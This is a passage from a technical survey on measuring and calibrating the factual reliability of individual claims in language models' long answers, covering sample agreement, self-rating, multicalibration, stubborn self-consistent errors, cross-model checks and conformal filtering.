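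Liu and Wu's appendix lists the agreement Brier scores used here under a smaller set of 683 people, but the labels on the two sets were probably swapped. Adding 0.152 to the raw ASCE of 0.323 gives 0.475, which exactly matches one of the two raw Brier scores. The figures for the smaller set and for Mistral also fit only if the labels are swapped.

The paper doesn't say whether raw agreement was too high or too low, but the same figures allow a rough answer. Suppose every score was too high. The gap in a bin can then be at most $1 - a_b$, and

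$$(1-a_b)^2 = (1-a_b) - a_b(1-a_b)$$

Averaged over all the claims, the right-hand side is the share of false claims minus about 0.152. An ASCE of 0.323 would therefore require at least 47.5% of the claims to be false. In the self-endorsement study, 47% of the same Llama model's claims about a different group of people were false. People who turn up in Google searches are probably better known than that group, so Llama should have made fewer errors about them.

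The raw scores were therefore probably mostly too low. This would fit how agreement is scored, since a true detail gets zero if the other four biographies leave it out. A strict judge and missed retrievals would lower the scores further. The error is much larger than the raw errors of 0.10 to 0.17 that Bouchard and colleagues found with ten samples and no retrieval, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of the method.

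### Calibrated overall but wrong for a group

A score can be right on average but wrong for some subjects. Suppose 1,000 claims score 0.8. Of these, 800 are about famous people, and 90% of those are true. The other 200 are about obscure people, and 40% of those are true. In total, 720 + 80 = 800 claims are true, so the score is calibrated overall. But someone who asks about an obscure person will see "80%" next to claims that are true only 40% of the time.

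*Multicalibration* means that a score is calibrated within each of many groups, including overlapping ones. Liu and Wu formed 77 groups from five attributes: nationality, sex or gender, whether the person plays professional sport, whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties they have in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The number of Wikidata properties is a rough measure of how much information about the person is available online. Groups could combine two attributes, such as European women.

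Both repairs also have grouped versions. Grouped histogram binning finds the combination of group and score level with the largest error, weighted by size, and corrects it. It then repeats the search, because correcting the scores of claims about women also changes the scores of claims about European women and may create a new error there. Grouped Platt scaling adds a term to the formula for each group the person belongs to, so a claim about an obscure person can get a lower probability than an equally well-supported claim about a famous one.

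The table gives the typical gap between score and truth (the square root of the ASCE), first over all claims and then in the worst group.

| Method | Llama, all claims | Llama, worst group | Mistral, all claims | Mistral, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Histogram binning | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Grouped histogram binning | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
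| Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Grouped Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Ordinary Platt scaling gave almost perfect calibration overall but was still off by 0.24 in the worst group, people from Europe and the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. The five groups that gained most from grouped Platt scaling were the same for both models, and all had few Wikidata properties. One would expect this if models are less reliable about people who rarely appear in their training data. Some of the pattern may instead come from the labels. People with few Wikidata properties probably also have short Wikipedia pages, so more true claims about them would be labeled false.

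Knowing the groups also improved the overall Brier score, from 0.152 to 0.143 for Llama. Since overall calibration was already nearly perfect, this improvement must come from the extra information about the person, which helps to separate true claims from false ones. Histogram binning seems to gain even more from the groups, but part of that gain may arise because the grouped version used score levels fitted to the data, while the ordinary version used a fixed grid.

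Grouped repairs need a lot of data. On the set of 683 people, grouping reduced the typical gap in Llama's worst group only from 0.22 to 0.19, and it made Mistral's overall calibration slightly worse. Someone with a few hundred labelled claims would do better with plain Platt scaling and separate checks on one or two important groups, such as well-known and obscure subjects. Liu and Wu also adapted conformal prediction, a method for filtering whole answers, to groups.

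### Agreement and self-judgement together

*Atomic Calibration* leaves out recalibration so that it can compare the raw scores of different methods. It tested seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, all from 2023 or 2024. Agreement is the study's yes/no score from 20 samples. For the simplest form of self-judgement, the model rated its confidence in the claim from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the AUROC, for biographies and for WildHallu, the set based on real users' chats.

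| Model | Biographies, agreement | Biographies, self-rating | WildHallu, agreement | WildHallu, self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.111 / 0.820 | 0.053 / 0.798 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.100 / 0.825 | 0.106 / 0.732 | 0.095 / 0.783 | 0.043 / 0.812 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.109 / 0.838 | 0.415 / 0.642 | 0.095 / 0.825 | 0.082 / 0.704 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.112 / 0.834 | 0.114 / 0.716 | 0.086 / 0.777 | 0.040 / 0.792 |

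Agreement worked about equally well for small and large models, while self-rating improved greatly with model size. On biographies, the large models' self-ratings were almost as well calibrated as agreement but much worse at ranking claims. On WildHallu, the large models' self-ratings were better than agreement in both calibration and ranking. Self-rating takes one short prompt per claim and no samples, so it may be the better first choice for broad questions to a strong model.

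The two kinds of score also make different mistakes. They correlated less with each other than with other scores of their own kind. For Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, taking the harmonic mean of agreement and self-rating raised AUROC from 0.820 for agreement alone to 0.870, and halved the calibration error to 0.056. On biographies, AUROC rose less, from 0.831 to 0.840. Del and colleagues had found a similar benefit on short answers. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024), which grades answers on a scale instead of as true or false, also found that combining the two improved calibration, but warns that results depend on the choice of calibration measure.

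The best method in *Atomic Calibration* also takes account of how far the two scores disagree. If $A$ is the agreement score, $B$ the self-rating and $w$ the weight of agreement, its formula simplifies to

$$wA + (1-w)B - \gamma(B-A)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.1. A claim with scores of 0.4 and 0.8 and equal weights gets 0.584 instead of 0.6. For Llama 3 8B this brought the AUROC to 0.852 on biographies and 0.883 on WildHallu, with calibration errors of about 0.04 on both. The researchers tuned the weights on labelled claims, however, so these low errors partly reflect a mild form of recalibration. The harmonic mean had no such help.

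### Long scientific answers

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions. Twelve open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 generated the answers, including versions of Llama, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

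For multiple-choice questions, the model evaluated each option separately, generating reasoning and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. It did this ten times per option, and an answer's agreement score was the share of the other nine with the same verdict. For arithmetic, the program compared the final numbers. Müller and colleagues tested three other scores on the same answers: verbalized confidence, P(True) and *claim-conditioned probability*, which multiplies confidences for the individual tokens.

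Of the four measures, only agreement was well calibrated. Verbalized confidence and P(True) stayed close to 1 for most models whether the answer was right or wrong, although the gpt-oss models' stated confidence was somewhat more informative on hard questions. Claim-conditioned probability was near zero for almost every long answer because it multiplies hundreds of numbers below 1.

Müller and colleagues distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence. Recalibration can fix a score that is always ten points too high, but if almost every answer gets the same score, no function of that score can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The ECE can hide this problem, as it did for the constant 0.5 in the example, so they also show the full reliability diagrams.

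However, one of their summary measures can overstate calibration. It is the correlation between the score and the share of correct answers across bins, which equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. The original scores in the example with twenty claims would have a correlation of 1 despite an ECE of 0.20. The multiple-choice design also favours agreement between scores and correctness. When nine answers label an option correct and one labels it incorrect, exactly one side is right. As long as the majority is usually right, high scores will go with correct verdicts and low scores with errors.

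The benchmark also measures agreement only on the final answer. Ten solutions can reach the same number through different steps, some of them false, and all would score 1. Müller and colleagues considered scoring the separate claims but rejected it as too resource-intensive. In their trials, extraction often produced tens or hundreds of claims per answer, many of them trivial. Their results suggest that agreement stays informative after long reasoning, but they don't show that it is calibrated for the claims within that reasoning.

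### Evidence on newer models

Published tests of how well agreement between samples is calibrated for claims in long answers use older models. The newest models in the studies discussed here are from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. The evidence on 2026 models comes from questions with short answers, and most of it concerns stated confidence.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of agreement in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They tested commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families on three sets of open-ended questions, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Agreement had a lower calibration error than verbalized confidence for most combinations of model and question set.

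The usual way of measuring agreement is to pick the most common answer and report its share of the same samples, which biases the estimate upward. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. In ten samples, one answer will usually lead by chance, and the most common answer's share will average 0.62 instead of 0.5. Choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another corrects this. Checking a claim from a main response against separate samples also avoids the bias, but counting the main response as support for its own claim brings some of it back.

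The direction of the calibration error seems to vary between models. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), models compared other models' answers, and agreement among repeated verdicts overstated accuracy for the Llama models and gpt-oss-20B but understated it for Qwen 32B. A correction fitted on one model could therefore worsen another model's calibration.

The calibration of stated confidence varies just as much. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for a probability with each multiple-choice answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a smoothed calibration error of 0.059 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.115, even though Gemini answered more questions correctly. Calibration also depends on the type of question. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly calibrated on factual questions, but by the fifth turn of a conversation on technical questions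 it was about 95% confident and 80% correct.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of question answering by AI agents, found stated confidences clustered so closely that recalibration can't repair them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.5%, and 83% of them were correct. Lowering all these confidences to 83% would fix the average but wouldn't help anyone find the 21 wrong answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more levels of confidence, which gives a recalibration function more distinct values to adjust.

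## When the samples agree on a false claim

Suppose Ada Morrow was born in York, but all five samples give Leeds. The false claim then scores 1.0, as high as any fact the model has learned well. Agreement measures how consistent a model's output is, and a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they would give Leeds too. Recalibration doesn't help much either, since it lowers the score of every unanimously supported claim by the same amount.

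On hard questions, samples can often agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people on a university course put difficult questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On GPQA's four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, the corresponding error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

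Part of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, so its choice depended partly on the position of the options. Biographies have no answer options, so the rates shouldn't be applied to them.

### Where stable mistakes come from

The simplest reason samples agree on a false claim is that the claim is a common misconception. If many pages in the training text repeat a false statement, a model that has learned to imitate the text will repeat it too.

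Samples can also agree on a false claim when two people share a name. Suppose the training text contains a great deal about a painter called Ada Morrow, born in Leeds, and very little about the chemist of the same name. Every sampled biography of the chemist might then give Leeds as the birthplace, even though no page in the training text was wrong.

Mere associations in training data can also mislead a model. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on some of these people and tested them on others. Several methods for detecting false answers worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most failed when it reached 0.9. Models with a billion parameters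 were no better at admitting ignorance than models with 100 million.

That experiment used token probabilities and internal signals, not agreement between samples. The researchers also studied real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They drew ten answers to each SimpleQA question and counted how often the names in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the names in the most common answer. The ten answers tended to agree more when this overlap was higher. But the overlap is only a rough measure of misleading association, because names that share many articles are often connected in a way that makes the answer right.

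### The 2025 study of self-consistent errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines these mistakes strictly. The model answers a question once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and all 16 have the same meaning, the first answer is a *self-consistent error*. Any other wrong first answer is an inconsistent error.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on TriviaQA and SciQ, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the bigger models' errors. The low sampling temperature probably inflated the counts of self-consistent errors for all sizes.

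Wrong reference answers could produce the same pattern, because a strong model that consistently gave the right answer would be marked wrong each time. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If wrong reference answers were the main cause, the overlap should be much larger.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's *hidden states*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two question sets. The number of errors was the same in both columns.

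| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probes on two models, other question set | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probes on two models, same question set | 0.86 | 0.94 |

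The collapse in semantic entropy's performance follows almost automatically from the definition, which selects errors whose samples don't vary. Some correct answers do vary, so semantic entropy rates these errors as slightly more reliable than correct answers. The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative because neither method compares samples. They suggest that a model's internal signals also identify stable mistakes less clearly than other mistakes.

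The last two rows show the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe reads the second model's hidden states. The final score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda\,s_2$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two probes' scores and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen on labelled data. The second model only reads the answer once, so this takes much less computation than drawing samples from it. Much of the benefit seems to come from using a better reader. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.825 with its own probe, 0.874 with a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone, and 0.879 with both. Even a 3-billion-parameter Llama, whose probe was slightly worse than Qwen's own, raised the combined score to 0.845.

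### Repeated and varying errors in later tests

A detector based on agreement must do badly on errors selected because the samples agree, so a fair test needs a detector that doesn't rely on agreement. Darshan and colleagues (2026) aimed to provide such a test in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers per question from each of four models on three sets of factual questions. When all three answers were wrong, they called the error a *Ghost* if at least two matched and *Flickering* otherwise.

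Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. This made it possible to build a detector that uses information from the steps of a single run, such as when the answer's words became fixed and how confident the model was before that. The table gives the AUROC range across models and question sets.

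| Signal | Ghost errors | Flickering errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between extracted answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Different words in the full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Different embeddings of the full responses | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |
| Steps of a single run (diffusion models only) | 0.60–0.79 | 0.64–0.89 | 0.04–0.16 |

The top row is largely circular, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge, because almost the same calculation defines the groups and produces the score. The middle two rows use different calculations but the same three responses. In a further check on LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues used nine responses to assign the groups and nine others to measure variation. The gap remained on two question sets and nearly vanished on the third. The single-run signal is the most independent of the grouping, and its gap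 was statistically clear on all three question sets for LLaDA but on only one for Dream.

Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of errors for three of the models but 16% to 30% for Dream. These shares depend heavily on the matching rule, since two matching answers out of three are much easier to get than 16 out of 16. Requiring matching answers to entail each other lowered LLaDA's share on TriviaQA from 77% to 44%. The same question can also produce a repeated error in one model and varying errors in another. Asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

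In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) drew five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed, whether right or wrong. They then tested how well detectors could separate *stubborn* errors from equally consistent correct answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.02 to 0.08 lower on these questions than on the full set in four of six combinations of model and question set, and higher in the other two.

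This loss is much smaller than the one Tan and colleagues found. Their rule allowed no variation in the errors, while Liew and colleagues required only high consistency, so some useful variation must have remained in the errors they studied. If nine out of ten samples support a claim, the one that doesn't may therefore still be a useful sign that the claim is false, even if unanimous samples give no such sign.

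### Early mistakes in long answers

In long answers, samples can also agree on false claims because the model invents details to fit an early mistake. If several samples start with the same wrong premise, the invented details in one can support those in another.

*IUQ* gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing-car designer. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect and added a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims in the answer were false. Three of the five samples supported the claim that he was an Irish architect. But when the model was asked only for his profession, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

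The method turns such contradictions into a score. In a fresh session, the model answers each question about a claim $c_i$ three times. It then estimates what share of the answers to question $q$ contradicts the claims made so far, including $c_i$. If $X_q$ is that share and $n_i$ is the number of questions, the claim's *faithfulness* is

$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_q X_q$$

For Byrne's profession, the contradiction scores of the three answers were 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a faithfulness of 0.17. The answer "architect" scored 0.5 even though it doesn't contradict the claim, so the model's scoring of its own contradictions is evidently noisy.

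An unfaithful claim also counts against the claims that follow it, by an amount that shrinks with distance:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly the influence of earlier claims fades. The first three claims about Byrne had faithfulness scores of 0.17, 0.40 and 0.58. If the influence halves with each claim, the third claim's weight is $0.42 + 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.83 = 0.93$, more than twice the 0.42 it would be without the earlier claims.

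The last step combines this weight with the consistency score $S(c_i)$, which measures plain agreement. The paper gives the uncertainty as $U(c_i) = S(c_i)\,W(c_i)$, which must be an error. By that formula, more support would make a claim more uncertain, and a claim that no sample supports would have no uncertainty. The text describes the opposite, with contradictions reducing the credit a claim gets for agreement.

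Across six models with five samples each, the method raised the average AUROC over plain agreement from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on LongFact. It beat plain agreement for every model on both sets, by 0.01 to 0.05. Most of the gain came from the separate questions. On the four models used to test the parts of the method, plain agreement averaged 0.825 on biographies. Adding the contradictions without any influence on later claims raised the average to 0.849, and including that influence raised it to 0.856.

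To test whether earlier claims matter, the researchers compared the answers with the claims that come *after* $c_i$ instead. This removed part of the gain in 11 of 12 cases. However, the altered version also stopped comparing the answers with $c_i$ itself, which could explain the loss even if early mistakes had no effect.

The method reportedly uses 47.3% more tokens than the graph method of Jiang and colleagues. That comparison includes the tokens spent on grading claims against Wikipedia, which is unnecessary in ordinary use. Without those tokens, the questions, answers and contradiction checks increase token use by about 81%.

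Asking about a claim separately can expose a mistake that depends on the surrounding text, but only if the model answers differently without that text. If the model gives Leeds as Morrow's birthplace in the biography and in reply to every direct question, the false claim keeps its high score.

### Rephrasing the question

Some mistakes that recur across samples depend on how the question is worded. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a model repeatedly denied that 3,691 is a prime number, but answered correctly when asked whether its only factors are itself and one. Their method has a language model write ten versions of the question and compares the answers to these with the original answer.

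With GPT-3.5, this raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on questions about primes, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 on questions about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Those results overstate how well the method works, because the correct answer was "yes" to every prime question and "no" to every senator question. A rewording that pushed the model towards the right word would score perfectly without testing the model's knowledge. On two sets of open questions, where this wasn't possible, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77.

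Rephrasing the prompt helps only if the mistake depends on the wording. It should do little against a misconception or a confused identity, which the model would repeat however the question was worded. Biography prompts also leave less room for rephrasing, since "Write a biography of Ada Morrow" and "Tell me about Ada Morrow's life" are nearly the same prompt.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same mistake. If one model always answers Leeds and another usually answers York, comparing them reveals a possible error that sampling only the first model would miss.

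Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with the total number of samples fixed at ten, comparing ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models of similar size. The added term is the average similarity among the first model's answers minus their average similarity to the other models' answers, so it is large when the first model's answers are similar to each other but not to the rest. Among the 5% of cases with the most consistent answers, this term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

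Adding it raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks, including by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.58. The gains were small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several acceptable answers, but the models may also share the misconceptions the dataset was built around.

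This remedy depends on how often models share mistakes, and the figures seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong.

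The figures differ largely because the studies count different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. The higher figures cover only questions that the models being compared got wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, while an open question about a birthplace allows hundreds. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, as did models from the same developer, so the remedy may weaken as models improve.

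The usual advice is to pick a second model from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 30% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both accept a given false claim from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 20% of false claims reduces it to 12.6%. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one kind of probe in a study of 15 open models. The actual rate of shared errors was 9.8% within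 families and 8.9% across them, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher across families. Accuracy is therefore the better guide when choosing the second model.

A second model also needs information about the subject. In the *SAC3* tests, two small models refused to answer many of the senator questions, and checks that relied on them alone caught only 21% and 46% of the false answers. If the subject is an obscure chemist, both models may lack the information needed to check the claim.

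### Signals inside the model

Probes need labelled claims and access to the model's internals. They also assume that a stable mistake leaves some trace there. In experiments by Wang, Dong and colleagues, probes lost accuracy along with the other detectors when the mistake came from a strong association in the training data, which suggests that the trace is weaker in those cases.

Liew and colleagues' method needs access to the internals but no labels. Their hypothesis is that a well-supported fact survives small disturbances inside the model, while a memorised mistake is brittle. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the question and look at the *gradient*, which describes how changing the model's parameters would change the probability of its answer. If $g$ is the gradient before the noise and $g'$ the gradient after it, the score is

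$$\lVert g\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr)$$

The score is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes the gradient's direction. On the questions with consistent answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 with two Llama models, ahead of the best rival in all six tests, though by as little as 0.005. The method works on names in short answers and hasn't been tried on biographies. Anyone who has only a chatbot's text cannot use it.

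The method has particular trouble with rare facts. Liew and colleagues warn that a true detail the model may have memorised from a single page can look as brittle as a mistake. They consider this caution desirable where errors have serious consequences, but it means that the method may reject the details for which no other evidence is available.

### True details that most samples leave out

Agreement can also give a true claim a low score. Suppose Ada Morrow did spend a year in Cairo and the model has learned this, but only one in ten sampled biographies has room to mention it. The claim then scores about 0.1.

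If a share $m$ of the samples mentions a topic, and a share $k$ of those supports the claim, the expected score is $mk$. For the year in Cairo, $m$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 1. If every biography mentions a prize but the model is guessing among ten prizes, $m$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.1 for each prize. Both expected scores are 0.1, so the score alone can't be used to distinguish an optional detail from a guess. Dropping the samples that don't mention the topic would leave only $k$, but that did worse in the earlier tests.

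A direct question can help because it makes every answer address the topic. If the model names Cairo each time someone asks where Morrow lived abroad, the low score probably reflects the length of the biographies. In the answer about Rory Byrne, only one sample in five supported one of the awards, and direct questions produced two different awards, neither of them the one in the answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

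*IUQ* isn't designed to recover true details that few samples support, because it still relies on the share of supporting samples. Adding a second model can make the problem worse. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was a poor sign of error on tasks where different models were good at different questions, because the other models' wrong answers contradicted the model that was right. A true detail that only one model has learned would look like a mistake for the same reason.

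Comparing samples can also flag a correct short answer as false. In another *SAC3* example, ChatGPT answered a question about senators correctly at temperature 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature, so the comparison would have flagged the correct answer. In biographies, the more common cause is probably that the samples omit a correct claim. Omission may explain part of the loss of correct claims in Bouchard and colleagues' filtering test, where more than half of the claims the filter removed were correct.

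## Using the scores to filter, rewrite and train

Deleting the weakest claims from an answer requires only a score that ranks them. Rewriting an answer from its best-supported claims, as in the self-endorsement study, also requires a cut-off for which claims to keep. If the score is shown to readers as a probability, it must also be calibrated on labelled claims about similar subjects.

Some readers would rather have a shorter answer they can trust as a whole than a score for every claim. Producing the shorter answer requires labelled answers, but the scores don't have to be calibrated.

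### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to turn almost any score into a guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to claims. The user picks an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, such as 0.2, and the method finds a score threshold such that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every claim left in a new answer after filtering is correct. The procedure has six steps.

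1. Collect $n$ prompts like the ones the filter will face, generate an answer to each, and split the answers into claims.
2. Score every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers at temperature 1 and counted how many supported the claim, using GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.
3. Label every claim true or false.
4. For each answer, find its *safe threshold*, the lowest one that removes all its false claims. This lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
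5. Sort the $n$ safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
6. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold and have a language model write up the rest.

Suppose nine labelled answers have safe thresholds of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ and the threshold is 0.75, so the filter would delete the claim that Ada Morrow was born in Leeds in 1931, which scored 0.4. The new answer's own safe threshold is unknown. If its prompt comes from the same source as the other nine, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it is at most 0.75 with probability 8/10. A 95% guarantee would need a tenth labelled threshold, and there are only nine, so the filter would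 have to delete everything. That guarantee requires at least 19 labelled answers.

The scores don't need to be calibrated, because doubling every score would also double the threshold, and the filter would keep the same claims. The guarantee would hold even for random scores, but the filter would then delete far more true claims.

The method assumes that new prompts and labelled prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are all drawn at random from one collection. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so the failure rate can be much higher for obscure people than for famous ones. A threshold set on a small labelled set may also miss the target by chance. When Mohri and Hashimoto set the threshold on 25 answers and tested it on another 25, the share of fully correct answers matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across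 random splits was about nine percentage points.

### How much the filter deletes

Requiring every claim in an answer to be true is a strict standard. If an answer has 25 claims and each is independently 98% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 60%. For a 90% chance, each would have to be 99.6% likely.

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three question sets, which covered biographies, Natural Questions and mathematics problems. Between 25% and 30% of the biographies were free of errors, and removing around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On Natural Questions, 78% of the answers were fully correct before filtering, and removing a quarter of the claims raised this by about 15 points. Removing a tenth of the claims gave a similar improvement on the mathematics problems.

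The text that survives filtering is usually vaguer. Filtering removed the date of birth and award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept the outline of his career. For the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, it left only a statement that the model was uncertain and a suggestion to use a search engine. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, so the guarantee by itself doesn't show that the filtered answers are useful.

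### Thresholds and guarantees that depend on the prompt

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address both the uneven failure rates and the loss of claims. They replace the single threshold with a regression that uses features of the prompt to predict the threshold that would make 90% of similar answers safe. They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies, grouped by how many views each person's Wikipedia page had. The failure rate stayed close to the target in every group, whereas with a single threshold it varied between groups. The filter achieved this by deleting more claims about little-known people and fewer about famous ones.

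A better score also lets the filter keep more claims. Cherian and colleagues combined support among samples with the model's stated confidence, its P(True) and the claim's position in the answer, and chose the weights that kept the most claims. On medical questions, with a 90% guarantee, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

That still deletes most of the answer, so they also tried fixing the share of claims to keep, at about 70%, and letting the guarantee vary. For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The reader sees the 63%, so this number has to be calibrated. On test questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. A 63% chance that medical advice contains no errors is not reassuring, but readers who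 see it know to check the advice.

These refinements need many more labels. The medical tests used 2,354 labelled answers for calibration alone. A language model labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a model had also written, so the guarantee applies only to agreement with those references. The scores separated true from false claims less well on the biographies, and Cherian and colleagues had to allow up to three false claims per answer in the main tests to keep a useful amount of text.

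### When new answers differ from the labelled ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the exchangeability assumption fails in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They gave the model reference documents along with the question. They scored claims by comparing them with those documents or by asking a language model for its confidence, rather than by measuring agreement between samples. But the threshold works the same way with any scoring method.

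In one experiment, the threshold was set using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers and then applied to answers by the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics and at high targets. Some scores based on entailment still met the target, but they removed many more true claims. Anyone who switches to a new model should therefore label some of its answers and set the threshold again.

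They also replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which made reliability drop sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought reliability back to the target, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty. Agreement between samples might catch planted claims more easily, because most of them wouldn't appear in the model's other answers, but nobody has shown this here.

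A small entailment model did about as well as prompting gpt-oss-20b for its confidence, and by the paper's estimates it used about a thirtieth of the computation per pass.

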